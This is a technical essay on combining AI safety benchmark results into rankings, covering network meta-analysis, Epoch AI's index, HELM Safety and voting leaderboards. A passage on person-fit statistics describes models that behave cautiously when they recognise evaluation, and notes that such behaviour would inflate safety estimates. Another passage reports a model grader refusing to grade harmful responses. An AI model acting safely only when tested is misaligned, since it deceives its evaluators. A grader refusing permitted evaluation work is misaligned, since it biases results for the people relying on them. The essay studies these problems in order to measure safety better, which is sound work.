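In November 2026 the index moved to a Bayesian model, which Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the new version. Each score varies around the value μ that the formula predicts, with a standard deviation of

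2σ_b√(μ(1 − μ))

where σ_b is a noise level estimated separately for each benchmark. A model needs at least four scores between 0.1 and 0.9 to be included. Two models fix the published scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

Epoch AI illustrates the slopes with two benchmarks of equal difficulty. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, a model must gain about 13 index points for its expected score to rise from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks, the same increase takes about 35 points.

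### The link to network meta-analysis

Taking the log odds of both sides of Ho and colleagues' formula gives

logit(score) = α_b × C_m − α_b × D_b

If every slope is 1, this becomes

logit(score) = −D_b + C_m

which is the additive network model, logit(p) = study level + model effect. The study level is the benchmark's difficulty with its sign reversed, and the model effect is the model's capability. With equal slopes, the two fields are using the same model for the expected scores.

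With free slopes, the gap between models A and B on benchmark b becomes

logit(B) − logit(A) = α_b(C_B − C_A)

so a steep benchmark stretches every gap by the same factor. An indirect comparison has to divide each gap by its benchmark's slope before subtracting:

C_B − C_C = (B − A on test 1)/α₁ − (C − A on test 2)/α₂

In the invented example with models A, B and C, B minus C was −0.81 + 1.10 = 0.29 with equal slopes, so C was safer. If the harder test's slope is 1.5 times the easier test's, B minus C is −0.81 + 1.10/1.5 = −0.08, so B is very slightly safer. The order switches when the harder test's slope is about 1.35 times the easier test's.

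Estimating that ratio requires at least two common comparators, meaning models that took both tests, and checking the estimate requires a third. The comparators also have to differ clearly in safety, or the estimate will be very imprecise.

Slopes can differ even if every prompt obeys the additive model. Suppose two models are one unit apart on every prompt. Their overall scores are also one unit apart if all the prompts are equally difficult, but only about 0.6 apart in the middle of the scale if the difficulties follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2. The spread of difficulty is therefore itself an effect modifier. A wider spread has the advantage, as *A benchmark is a sensor* explains, of letting one benchmark separate models over a wider range of capability.

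Free slopes, unlike equal slopes, can also account for a very high-scoring model's score falling on a flatter test while a mid-scoring model's score rises. But as long as the slopes are positive, the models' expected order is the same on every test, so free slopes can't represent one model being safer than another on fraud but less safe on cyberattacks.

### Variation that the index leaves out

The 2025 formula has no equivalent of the random-effects term u, which allows for each model being stronger or weaker in a particular study. The formula's error bars show how far an estimated capability could move before the fit became 5% worse, so they are not confidence intervals.

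The benchmark noise σ_b in the new index partly fills this gap, because it covers sampling error and the strengths and weaknesses of particular models. Epoch AI's starting assumption for σ_b centres on 0.1. For a score near 50%, that is about 0.4 in log odds, equivalent to a between-study standard deviation (τ) of 0.57. This τ is close to the typical value in medicine, though τ excludes sampling error.

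However, the index treats the noise on different benchmarks as independent. If one developer's models do unusually well on every coding test, each extra coding test narrows the interval around an overestimate. A network meta-analysis that treats related studies as independent has the same problem.

The index also doesn't account for how many questions each score is based on. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight. In a network meta-analysis, each half would have twice the sampling variance, so the total weight would stay the same if τ were zero. If τ were positive, the two halves together would gain some weight unless the analyst recorded that they came from the same benchmark.

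### Free slopes on the known answer

The exercise with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 can test whether free slopes improve an indirect comparison of safety. Four weaker models had scores on both HarmBench and AIR-Bench, which is enough to estimate the ratio of the slopes. The table gives GPT-5's lead over Claude on AIR-Bench, in log odds. As before, each column leaves out one score for each of the two models.

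| Method | GPT-5 on AIR-Bench, Claude on HarmBench | GPT-5 on HarmBench, Claude on AIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Actual gap on AIR-Bench | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Equal slopes | −0.02 | 1.86 |
| Free slopes | −0.82 | 3.17 |

Letting the slopes vary freely made both estimates much worse, even though it fitted the four visible models far better. The misfit statistic Q fell from 10.0 to about 1.1, which could easily occur by chance, so an analyst would have lost the only warning that the tests disagreed.

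The four weaker models were about 1.35 times as far apart on AIR-Bench as on HarmBench, so the fitted slope was steeper for AIR-Bench. That pattern did not hold for the stronger models, GPT-5 and Claude, whose gap on AIR-Bench was only 0.27 times their gap on HarmBench. Six models and two tests are too few to tell whether free slopes usually make linking less accurate, but in this case a good fit among the common comparators was not enough to make the link hold for other models.

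### Whether one number can describe safety

The index assumes that one number captures each model's capability, a simplification supported by fairly strong evidence. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, not much below the 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category. By contrast, the average correlation among Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' eight safety benchmarks was only 0.10.

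Tests of over-refusal are hard to put on the same scale as other safety tests. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted all eight benchmarks to a single trait, HarmBench had a loading (a measure of how strongly a test reflects the trait) of +0.92, while OR-Bench-Hard, which tests over-refusal, had −0.64. Epoch AI's method allows only positive slopes, so it can't represent this negative relationship. Reversing OR-Bench-Hard's scores would make it agree well with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, but the combined scale would then measure strictness, and a model that refused every request would score highest.

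### Developers' particular strengths

Even for capability, a single score doesn't capture differences between developers. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which asks models where a picture was taken. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. They call this weak evidence that the two developers optimise for different things.

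These deviations bias an indirect comparison when each developer has run its model only on the tests that suit it, which is likely when developers choose their own safety tests.

Ho and colleagues also compared benchmarks that leading developers had reported with benchmarks that none of them had reported. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, a difference that could be due to chance. The best models were then improving by about 0.55 units a year. The small difference is mildly reassuring, but an average over all developers could hide a large advantage for one of them. Epoch AI says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively. A similar analysis of safety benchmarks should make this comparison separately for each developer.

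Results for individual prompts allow a further check using a person-fit statistic, which measures how surprising a model's pattern of passes and failures is, given its overall ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, either on every prompt or only on some. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the statistic flagged at least 80% of the runs in which models were cautious only on some prompts, but just 35% of those in which they were cautious throughout. If a model recognises every prompt as a test and behaves well on all of them, the statistic will usually fail to flag it, and the method will overestimate the model's safety.

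### Unequal settings

Changing a test's settings can affect a score as much as switching to a different test. Anthropic reported 65% for a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Epoch AI ran the same test 16 times and got an average of 55%. Epoch AI attributes the difference, about 0.42 in log odds, to settings, but couldn't identify which one because evaluators often don't report details such as the prompt.

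Researchers outside the laboratories are no better at reporting settings. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined thousands of papers that evaluate language models and found that only 21.2% of the full-text papers on reasoning models stated whether reasoning was on or off.

Keeping each model's highest score makes sense for an index of peak capability. For safety, it would describe each model in its safest tested configuration, which may not be the one a customer uses. In Anthropic's harmful-request test, the rule would keep only the scores with the claude.ai system prompt, and that prompt reversed the order of Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. The rule would also favour models tested under many settings, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

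### Scores near the ceiling

To be included in the index, a model needs at least four scores between 0.1 and 0.9, which would often exclude the safest models. GPT-5 scored 0.98 on HarmBench and 0.93 on AIR-Bench, so neither score would count. Gray Swan's prompt injection test wouldn't count for Fable 5.1 either, because attacks succeeded no more than 1% of the time.

Relaxing the rule wouldn't help much. With σ_b at 0.1, the noise in the difference between models at 0.98 and 0.92 has a standard deviation of about 0.06, as large as the difference itself. The obvious remedy is to use harder scenario sets on which even the best models sometimes fail.

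The index changes a score of 1 to 0.999 before fitting. That value is arbitrary, and *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) reports that the choice affects the results. If a safety index made the same change, a model with no failures in 100 prompts would get the same score as one with no failures in 5,694, although the upper limits on their failure rates would be 3% and 0.05%. Using the counts directly, as in an ordinary logistic regression, would keep that difference.

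A grader that sometimes passes unsafe responses gives even the least safe model a score above zero, much as guessing does on a multiple-choice test. Adding such a minimum score to the statistical model improved its fit, by one standard measure, on only one of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' eight benchmarks, HarmBench, perhaps because its grader was lenient on some prompts. The correction for grader errors has the same form as the correction for guessing, but a grader's error rates, unlike the chance of guessing correctly, are not known in advance.

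### Few models, many of them related

Estimates for individual prompts are unstable with fewer than 200 models, whereas educational testers usually have thousands of test-takers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models in half and used one half to pick the 25 most discriminating prompts. On HarmBench, those prompts retained only 38% of their estimated discrimination in the other half. Adding prior assumptions that discouraged extreme values raised this to 76%.

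Related models, such as the 36 from the Qwen family in that sample, provide less information about a benchmark's difficulty than the same number of unrelated models. If the deviations of those 36 from the common scale had a pairwise correlation of 0.5, they would provide about as much information as two unrelated models. Even with a correlation of 0.1, they would provide only as much as eight. A difficulty estimated mostly from one family may be wrong for other developers' models, and the calculated interval will be too narrow because the fit treats the models as independent.

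### What several safety dimensions would require

A version with several dimensions would give each model a separate number for each trait, such as refusal strictness and truthfulness:

logit(p) = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + … − d + u

Each benchmark has a slope for every trait. Slopes can be negative, so stricter models can score lower on a test of over-refusal. The benchmark's difficulty is d, and u is the random term for a model's deviation on that benchmark. To allow for related models, the analyst would split u into a part shared by all of a developer's models and a part specific to each model.

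A scale with three traits needs much more data than a scale with one. A one-trait scale has two arbitrary constants, while a three-trait scale has 12, because analysts can shift, stretch or mix the traits without changing any prediction. Placing a new benchmark on three traits takes at least four models whose positions are already known and which differ on each trait separately. Checking the result takes more models. Placing a new model takes at least three scores, from benchmarks that reflect the traits in different proportions.

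Fits with several traits can also be unstable. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* adds traits such as fluid intelligence to Epoch AI's method. Four of its ten runs converged to a different solution, which moved some forecasts by months or years. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used up to about 25,000 parameters for 134 models in their most flexible fits. With so few models, it is safer to fit each benchmark separately first, as they did for their main results.

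Separate indices for separate traits would be simpler. In *Domain-specific ECI*, Epoch AI builds its mathematics and software indices by keeping the difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimating only the models' capabilities. It couldn't do this for cybersecurity because the general index had almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so it first added 34 and refitted everything. A safety index would have to start the same way, with enough models taking several tests of each trait.

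Estimating the traits together, instead of building separate indices, lets an AI model's results on one trait help predict another. How much they help depends on the correlation between the traits. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated a correlation of 0.65 between refusal strictness and contextual harm, so knowing a model's strictness exactly would reduce the standard deviation of a prediction about contextual harm by only 24%. The correlation between strictness and truthfulness was 0.01, so knowing strictness would make almost no difference to a prediction about truthfulness. If one AI model has taken only refusal tests and another only truthfulness tests, a multidimensional statistical model would therefore give an extremely wide interval for the difference between them on either trait.

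## Producing a ranking, and how leaderboards produce theirs

A network analysis estimates the difference between every pair of models, with an interval for each estimate, but most readers want a list with the safest model at the top. Producing that list takes a further calculation, and the order can depend on how the analyst defines a high rank.

### From differences to ranks

Analysts usually produce a ranking by simulation. They draw one plausible set of effects from the fitted statistical model, sort the AI models from safest to least safe, record each one's position, and repeat this thousands of times. Each draw has to cover all the AI models together, because an error in the common comparator's results shifts several estimates in the same direction and so has little effect on their order. Drawing each AI model's effect separately would make the ranking look more uncertain than it is.

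Tu and colleagues give an example with 10,000 draws. Treatment A comes first in 5,000 of them, second in 4,000 and third in 1,000, so its rank probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The first of these is its probability of being best. Its 95% rank interval, which leaves out at most 2.5% of the draws at each end, runs from first to third.

A third summary, the surface under the cumulative ranking curve (SUCRA), uses all the rank probabilities. If F(r) is the probability of ranking r-th or better among n treatments, then

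SUCRA = [F(1) + F(2) + … + F(n − 1)]/(n − 1)

A's SUCRA is (0.5 + 0.9)/2 = 0.70. A treatment that always comes first has a SUCRA of 1, and one that always comes last has 0. *Ranking treatments in frequentist network meta-analysis works without resampling methods* (Rücker and Schwarzer, 2015) explains that SUCRA is the average rank on a reversed scale, (n − mean rank)/(n − 1), and also the average share of competitors that a treatment beats. The paper proposes a shortcut, the P-score, which needs no simulation. The analyst divides the estimated difference from each competitor by its standard error, converts each result to a probability with the normal distribution, and averages the probabilities. In the paper's diabetes example, SUCRA and the P-score never differed by more than about 0.01.

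### How a barely tested model can come first

In the invented example below, models X and Y have taken many tests and Z has taken one small test. Each model's advantage is how far its log odds of an unsafe response fall below those of a reference model, so higher is safer. The errors are normal and independent.

| Model | Advantage (standard error) | First | Second | Third | SUCRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
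| X | 0.50 (0.15) | 36% | 45% | 19% | 0.59 |
| Y | 0.45 (0.15) | 24% | 48% | 28% | 0.48 |
| Z | 0.30 (1.00) | 40% | 7% | 53% | 0.43 |

Z has the worst estimate of the three, but it is the most likely to be best and also the most likely to be worst. Its interval is so wide that its true value is probably well above or well below the other two, while X and Y split the remaining probability of being best. If further testing cut Z's standard error to 0.15 and left its estimate at 0.30, its probability of being best would fall from 40% to 9%. A developer could therefore improve its model's standing on this measure by having the model tested less.

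SUCRA puts the models in the same order as the estimates here, but as a model's standard error grows, its chance of beating any competitor approaches one half, and so does its SUCRA. A model with almost no results would therefore end up in the middle of the list, above models that evaluators have tested thoroughly and found to be unsafe. The rank intervals show the uncertainty better, since all three run from first to third.

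The same thing has happened with real drugs. *Agreement between ranking metrics in network meta-analysis* (Chiocchia, Nikolakopoulou and colleagues, 2020) describes a network of nine options for preventing cardiovascular disease in people with high blood pressure. One of them, a vaguely defined "conventional therapy", had appeared in only one trial. Its risk ratio for death against placebo had an interval from 0.21 to 3.44, so it might have prevented most deaths or tripled them. It ranked first by probability of being best and sixth by SUCRA. When the researchers artificially reduced that trial's standard error from 0.7 to 0.01, the therapy fell to third by probability of being best and rose to fourth by SUCRA.

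Such cases are uncommon in medicine. Across the 232 networks that Chiocchia and colleagues reanalysed, SUCRA's median rank correlation was 1 with the plain estimates and 0.9 with the probability of being best. The disagreements were largest where some treatments had much less evidence than others. AI safety networks usually have this imbalance, because the newest models have the fewest results. *Producing treatment hierarchies in network meta-analysis using probabilistic models and treatment-choice criteria* (Evrenoglou, Nikolakopoulou and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulation study in which rank probabilities tended to be too high for the treatment with the fewest studies.

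Chiocchia, White and Salanti (2022) argue in *The complexity underlying treatment rankings* that the probability of being best is a valid measure, but that it answers a question few patients would ask. They recommend choosing the question, and the measure that answers it, before the analysis. Cochrane's handbook advises against drawing conclusions from the probability of being best alone. Rücker and Schwarzer conclude that neither SUCRA nor their own P-score offers a major advantage over looking at the intervals around the estimated effects. *Network meta-analysis explained* recommends showing ranks with 95% intervals, next to the estimated effects, because a treatment can rank higher without any evidence that it works better.

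Ranks can still be informative when the evidence is strong. In the handbook's example of four treatments for heavy menstrual bleeding, hysterectomy came first in 96% of simulations. The hormonal coil Mirena came second in 40% and last in 37%, a split that its rounded mean rank of 3 doesn't show.

### Allowing for ties

One way to avoid ranking models on trivial differences is to set a minimum difference that counts. Evrenoglou and colleagues use the smallest difference that would justify choosing one treatment over another. They call a pair tied if the estimated difference is below this threshold, or if the interval extends past the threshold in both directions. They then build a ranking from the remaining preferences.

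With a threshold of 25% in the odds, or 0.22 in log odds, every pair in the invented example is a tie, because the largest difference, between X and Z, is 0.20. The method then produces no ranking, which is the right result for those data.

Measures of rank can't correct a faulty link, though. In the exercise with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the indirect estimate was −0.02 when GPT-5 had only its AIR-Bench score and Claude had only its HarmBench score. Simulating from the interval gives GPT-5 a 46% chance of being safer. When GPT-5 had only its HarmBench score and Claude had only its AIR-Bench score, the estimate was 1.86, which gives GPT-5 a chance above 99.9%. Allowing for a typical amount of variation between studies lowers the second figure only to about 98%. Rank probabilities include only the uncertainty that the analyst put into the simulation, so the analyst has to judge the links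 separately, for example with the confidence ratings that medical reviewers use.

### Averaging a complete table

Leaderboards mostly avoid the linking problem by giving every model the same tests. HELM Safety is the clearest example. When it launched in November 2024, Kaiyom and colleagues had results for all 24 models on all five scenario sets, so they could rank the models by a plain average. Stewart and colleagues report that by June 2026 the leaderboard had reached version 1.17.0 and covered 81 models.

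Equal weights don't give the five sets equal influence. In the Future of Life Institute's table from November 2025, the six models' HarmBench scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.98. On each of the other four sets, the best and worst models differed by 0.08 or less. HarmBench therefore accounts for about 82% of the variance in the six averages, although its weight is 20%.

The other sets contribute little because most models now pass nearly everything in them. Even by Stewart and colleagues' strict pass mark, mean pass rates in version 1.17.0 were between 0.92 and 0.94 on SimpleSafetyTests, AnthropicRedTeam and the harmful part of XSTest, compared with 0.67 on HarmBench. Stanford AIMS lists HarmBench as saturated too. That is reasonable for the best models, since GPT-5 scored 0.98 on it more than a year ago, but too pessimistic for the 81 models as a group.

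The choice of weights can also change the order. The table below recalculates the November 2025 ranking in three other ways, with ranks in brackets. The third column averages only the three sets that contain only harmful or adversarial requests. The fourth weights each set by its number of prompts at launch, and the fifth is a win rate.

| Model | Equal weights | Harmful requests only | Weighted by prompts | Win rate |
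|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.982 (1) | 0.990 (1) | 0.978 (2) | 0.80 (1) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.970 (2) | 0.967 (2) | 0.986 (1) | 0.68 (2) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.914 (3) | 0.873 (4) | 0.975 (3) | 0.60 (3) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.906 (4) | 0.877 (3) | 0.949 (5) | 0.46 (4) |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.866 (5) | 0.803 (5) | 0.964 (4) | 0.28 (5) |
| Grok 4 | 0.838 (6) | 0.760 (6) | 0.946 (6) | 0.18 (6) |

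Weighting each benchmark by its number of prompts puts Claude above GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 above Llama. Those weights are a poor choice, because BBQ's social-bias questions then make up 59% of the score. But equal weights are also a choice, and readers who care only about harmful requests would reasonably swap Gemini and Llama.

It is better to weight categories by how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying a model's failure rate in each category by the category's share of real conversations. On AIR-Bench, Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of requests about self-harm and 4.9% of requests involving hate or toxicity, about twice the rate. Hate and toxicity were also nearly three times as common in a large collection of real chats, so the estimated number of failures is about six times as high. This method ignores how severe each failure is. Only 36 of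 the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify their levels.

A plain average also doesn't show sampling error. Gemini leads Llama by 0.008, but the limited number of prompts in HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests alone gives that lead a standard error of about 0.008, if the two models' errors are independent. The order of Gemini and Llama could easily be due to chance. Stanford publishes the result for every prompt, so anyone can resample the prompts and calculate rank intervals like those from a network analysis.

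With many models, some differences will look significant by chance. The 81 models in HELM Safety form 3,240 pairs. If all the models were equally safe, a 5% test on every pair would find about 162 significant differences. The Holm correction reduces the risk of such false positives by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. For 3,240 pairs, the first threshold is about 0.000015.

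### Win rates

Some leaderboards rank models by win rate instead of by score. A model's win rate on a scenario set is the share of other models it beats, with a tie counting as half a win, and the leaderboard averages these rates over the sets. This prevents a set with widely spread scores, such as HarmBench, from dominating the ranking, but it also ignores the size of each win. Claude beat Gemini by 0.27 on HarmBench, and Gemini beat Claude by 0.02 on AnthropicRedTeam, but each result counts as one win.

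Win rates also depend on which other models are in the table. Suppose two new models are added, each scoring 0.99 on AnthropicRedTeam and 0.98 on XSTest, and each scoring worse than both Claude and Gemini on the other three sets. Gemini beats the new models on all five sets, while Claude beats them on only three. Gemini's win rate rises to 0.71 and Claude's falls to 0.66, so they swap ranks though neither model's scores have changed. A developer that entered several similar models could shift its rivals' ranks this way without intending to.

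### Combining safety with something else

A leaderboard that combines safety with another quality needs a formula, and different formulas favour different models. Li, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Libra-Leaderboard*, tested 26 models on 57 safety datasets and combined safety with capability. They rejected the plain average because it rewards a large gain on one quality as much as smaller gains on both. Their score measures the distance from a perfect result. With safety x and capability y, both between 0 and 1, it is

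1 − √{[(1 − x)² + (1 − y)²]/2}

A model with 0.95 for safety and 0.50 for capability has a plain average of 0.73, ahead of a model with 0.70 for both. The distance formula gives it 0.64, behind the other model's 0.70. That formula may suit a buyer who wants a balanced model, but a reader looking for the safest one should sort by the safety score alone, which the site allows.

The FORTRESS leaderboard from Scale Labs ranks models by an average risk score, which measures how readily they produce potentially harmful content, and shows the over-refusal score separately in brackets. Readers can then see whether a model ranks well because it refuses too much. HELM Safety's average makes this harder to see because it includes scores on XSTest's harmless requests.

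### Averages over whatever scores exist

Testing every model on every scenario is expensive, so many comparisons use whatever scores are available. The simplest method averages each model's available scores, which favors models that were tested only on easier scenarios.

In the November 2025 tables, for example, xAI had 0.84 on HELM Safety and 0.40 on AIR-Bench, an average of 0.62. Z.ai had no HELM Safety score, and the Future of Life Institute lists its AIR-Bench score as 0.55. Averaging the available scores puts xAI ahead, but Z.ai's model did better on AIR-Bench, the only test both companies' models took. The additive network model would keep Z.ai ahead because it compares the two on AIR-Bench and treats the missing HELM Safety score as unknown.

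Even that model can go wrong when a score is missing for a reason related to its value. Developers may leave out bad results, and graders can create gaps too. When Kaiyom and colleagues tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a grader for HELM Safety, it often refused to grade harmful responses. On the HarmBench responses of one weak model, DBRX Instruct, it graded only 72.8%. Dropping the ungraded responses would have removed many of the worst ones and made DBRX look safer. GPT-4o graded all of them, which was one reason the researchers chose it.

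Most scores are missing from large published collections. In the collection that Lin and Lin studied, developers had reported only 10.3% of the possible scores for 354 model configurations. Repeated benchmarks distort rankings most when the rankings use plain averages. When Lin and Lin added four exact copies of one benchmark at a time, models moved by a mean of 5.9 places in the plain-average ranking, about three times as far as in a ranking that estimates each benchmark's difficulty, as Epoch AI's index does.

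Their first method of giving less weight to similar benchmarks had a flaw that applies to any sparse table, where many scores are missing. If five benchmarks are identical, each gets a fifth of the weight, so a model that reported all five gets the full weight for that subject, while a model that reported one gets only a fifth. When copies of a benchmark were added, but only a quarter of the models with a score on the original also had scores on the copies, models moved 0.76 places with the weighting and 0.68 without it. Calculating the weights separately for each model, from the benchmarks it reported, reduced the movement to 0.15 places. The same problem would arise in safety if one developer reported five similar refusal tests and another reported one.

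Discarding all but a few benchmarks is a poor remedy. Lin and Lin found that rankings based on ten selected benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.804 with rankings on held-out benchmarks, compared with 0.839 for the full collection. When they used a broader set of models and removed 38 benchmarks for which developers had used conflicting settings, the advantage of the full collection was 0.024, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.050. That result looks significant on its own, but its p-value was 0.61 after a Holm correction for twenty comparisons. Differences in settings may therefore explain part of the apparent benefit of using more benchmarks.

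### Graded indices

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies instead of models. Its fourth edition, published in July 2026, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment, current harms and governance. The institute collected evidence until 3 June, partly through a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew well. The institute converted the letters to numbers from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+), averaged them within each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores. Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Mistral came last with 0.33.

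HELM Safety and AIR-Bench are only two of the nine indicators for current harms. The index has no fixed weights within a domain, but if an expert weighted the nine equally, HELM Safety would make up 1/54 of the overall grade. Going from the worst grade to the best on that indicator would then raise a company's overall score by 0.08. The index mostly measures how companies behave and what they disclose, so a company can score well on it with a model that performs poorly on safety tests.

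The weights matter here too. Meta came fourth overall, ahead of Z.ai and Alibaba, but got a D− for current harms while they each got a C−. A reader who cared only about current harms would rank Meta below both.

Small gaps in the index mean little. Z.ai scores 0.88 and Alibaba 0.87. If five experts graded a domain, one of them raising a single grade from D to D+ would add 0.01 to the overall score. The individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how much the experts disagreed or put an interval around a company's rank. The institute acknowledges other limits. It can't verify companies' claims, it may mistake poor transparency for poor practice, and it regards benchmark results as a minimum picture of current harms.

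A panel of experts can consider evidence that no benchmark covers, such as whistleblower protections or how a company responded to an incident. But the index is unsuitable for choosing between two models on a defined set of risks.

### Votes between pairs of models

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks models by votes. A user writes a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the user picks the better answer. The Future of Life Institute used Arena's ranking from 11 April 2026 to help choose which companies to grade. Libra-Leaderboard has a similar voting system for safety. Users can apply any of 12 built-in attacks to their prompt, then vote on which response is safer and which is more helpful. When Libra-Leaderboard launched in 2025, its rankings didn't include these votes because there were too few.

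The standard way to turn such votes into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each model a positive number ψ, its strength, and assumes that

P(X beats Y) = ψ(X)/[ψ(X) + ψ(Y)]

Taking log odds gives

logit P(X beats Y) = log ψ(X) − log ψ(Y)

This is a difference between two models' numbers, as in network meta-analysis, so it allows the same indirect comparisons. Suppose X beats Y in 60% of votes and Y beats Z in 70%. The odds are 1.5 and 2.33, and multiplying them gives 3.5, so the statistical model predicts that X would beat Z in 78% of votes, even if nobody has compared X and Z directly.

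The additive network model in fact implies the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose two models answer the same prompt, and a vote counts only when exactly one response is safe. If the two responses are otherwise independent, the odds that the safe one came from X equal X's odds of a safe response divided by Y's. The test's difficulty cancels, which leaves

log odds that X wins = effect of X − effect of Y

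For example, if X is safe on 90% of prompts and Y on 80%, their odds of being safe are 9 and 4, and X wins 9/13 = 69% of the votes that count. On a harder test where X is safe 60% of the time and Y 40%, X again wins 69%. The strength ψ is the exponential of the model effect.

Voting therefore relies on transitivity, as a network analysis does. Evrenoglou and colleagues explain that Bradley–Terry requires the preference between two options not to depend on which others are available, and that this requirement should be met whenever transitivity holds. Transitivity fails if one model is safer on fraud and another on cyberattacks, and users send different kinds of prompts to different pairs of models.

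A voting site can largely prevent that by choosing the two models at random after the user has written the prompt. Every pair then gets prompts from the same stream, which is never true of models tested in different developers' system cards. The stream can still change over time as new users arrive, so votes on an old model may be based on different prompts than votes on a new one.

Votes are a poor way to measure rare failures. If two models fail on 1% and 0.5% of prompts, exactly one of them fails in about 15 of every 1,000 votes, and the other votes contain almost no information about which is safer. Voters also have unknown error rates. They may reward a polite tone or be unable to tell whether technical instructions would cause harm. A vote for the better answer overall measures helpfulness at least as much as safety.

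### Selective submission and gaming

Lin and Lin note that selective disclosure also affects Arena's evidence, citing *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Singh and colleagues. The bias is the same as when a developer publishes only its best test result. Suppose a developer privately enters ten equally good versions of a model, each of which gets 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, and publishes only the best result. Each version's true win rate is 50%, with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. The best of ten results is on average 1.54 standard errors too high, so the published win rate would average 52.4%. Collecting fresh votes on the chosen version would remove this bias. If the versions really differ, some of the gain is real, but customers benefit only if they get the chosen version.

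Developers can also game a leaderboard by training on its public prompts. FORTRESS keeps some of its prompts private. Libra-Leaderboard planned to draw a new selection of datasets every quarter and to publish the previous quarter's prompts. Refreshing the tests makes training on them harder, but it brings back the linking problem, because a model tested in spring and another tested in autumn were tested on different prompts. To compare them, the leaderboard has to rerun the old model or keep some models in every round as common comparators.

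### The approaches side by side

The table compares the main methods. The network analysis column assumes that the analyst has properly done the checks on links, graders and evaluators.

| | Network analysis | Complete table | Average of available scores | Graded index | Pairwise votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared items | Within each study | Yes | Often not | Same indicators, different evidence | Within each vote |
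| Shared grader | Within each study | Yes | Rarely | Mostly, within a domain | No, many voters |
| Missing results | Estimated through common comparators | None, but some models are absent | Ignored | Left to the experts | Estimated through shared opponents |
| Uncertainty | Intervals and rank probabilities | Possible with results per prompt, often not shown | Usually none | None if grades are confidential | Intervals from the votes |
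| Assumptions stated | Yes | Partly, since weights imply a purpose | Rarely | Method yes, weights no | In the formula |
| Openness to gaming | Selective publication | Training on public prompts | Leaving out bad results | Favourable disclosure | Entering many versions, pleasing voters |
| Cost | Little computing, much expert time | Every model takes every test | Almost none | Months of research and an expert panel | Many thousands of votes |

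For the scenarios it contains, a complete table is better than a network analysis of scattered results because it doesn't require assuming that one test can stand in for another. For example, the interval around GPT-5's lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 on HarmBench runs from about 0.03 to 0.09. Unknown differences between tests could not have caused that lead, but differences in settings, or grader errors that differ between the models, could have.

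A complete table also provides the known results needed for a masking trial. Adding a model takes one new run on each scenario set, as long as the organisers keep the prompts, graders and settings unchanged.

The advantage applies only to the tests in the table. HELM Safety's five sets can't show how models behave as agents with tools, and Kaiyom and colleagues say that it can't certify any model as safe. Its HarmBench scores don't carry over even to other tests that use the same prompts. HELM Safety sends the requests directly, but the original HarmBench evaluation, as Stanford AIMS points out, wraps them in 16 kinds of attack and uses a different grader. A model's place on the leaderboard is a direct result for HELM Safety's version, and using it to predict results on the original requires the same kind of assumption as an indirect comparison.
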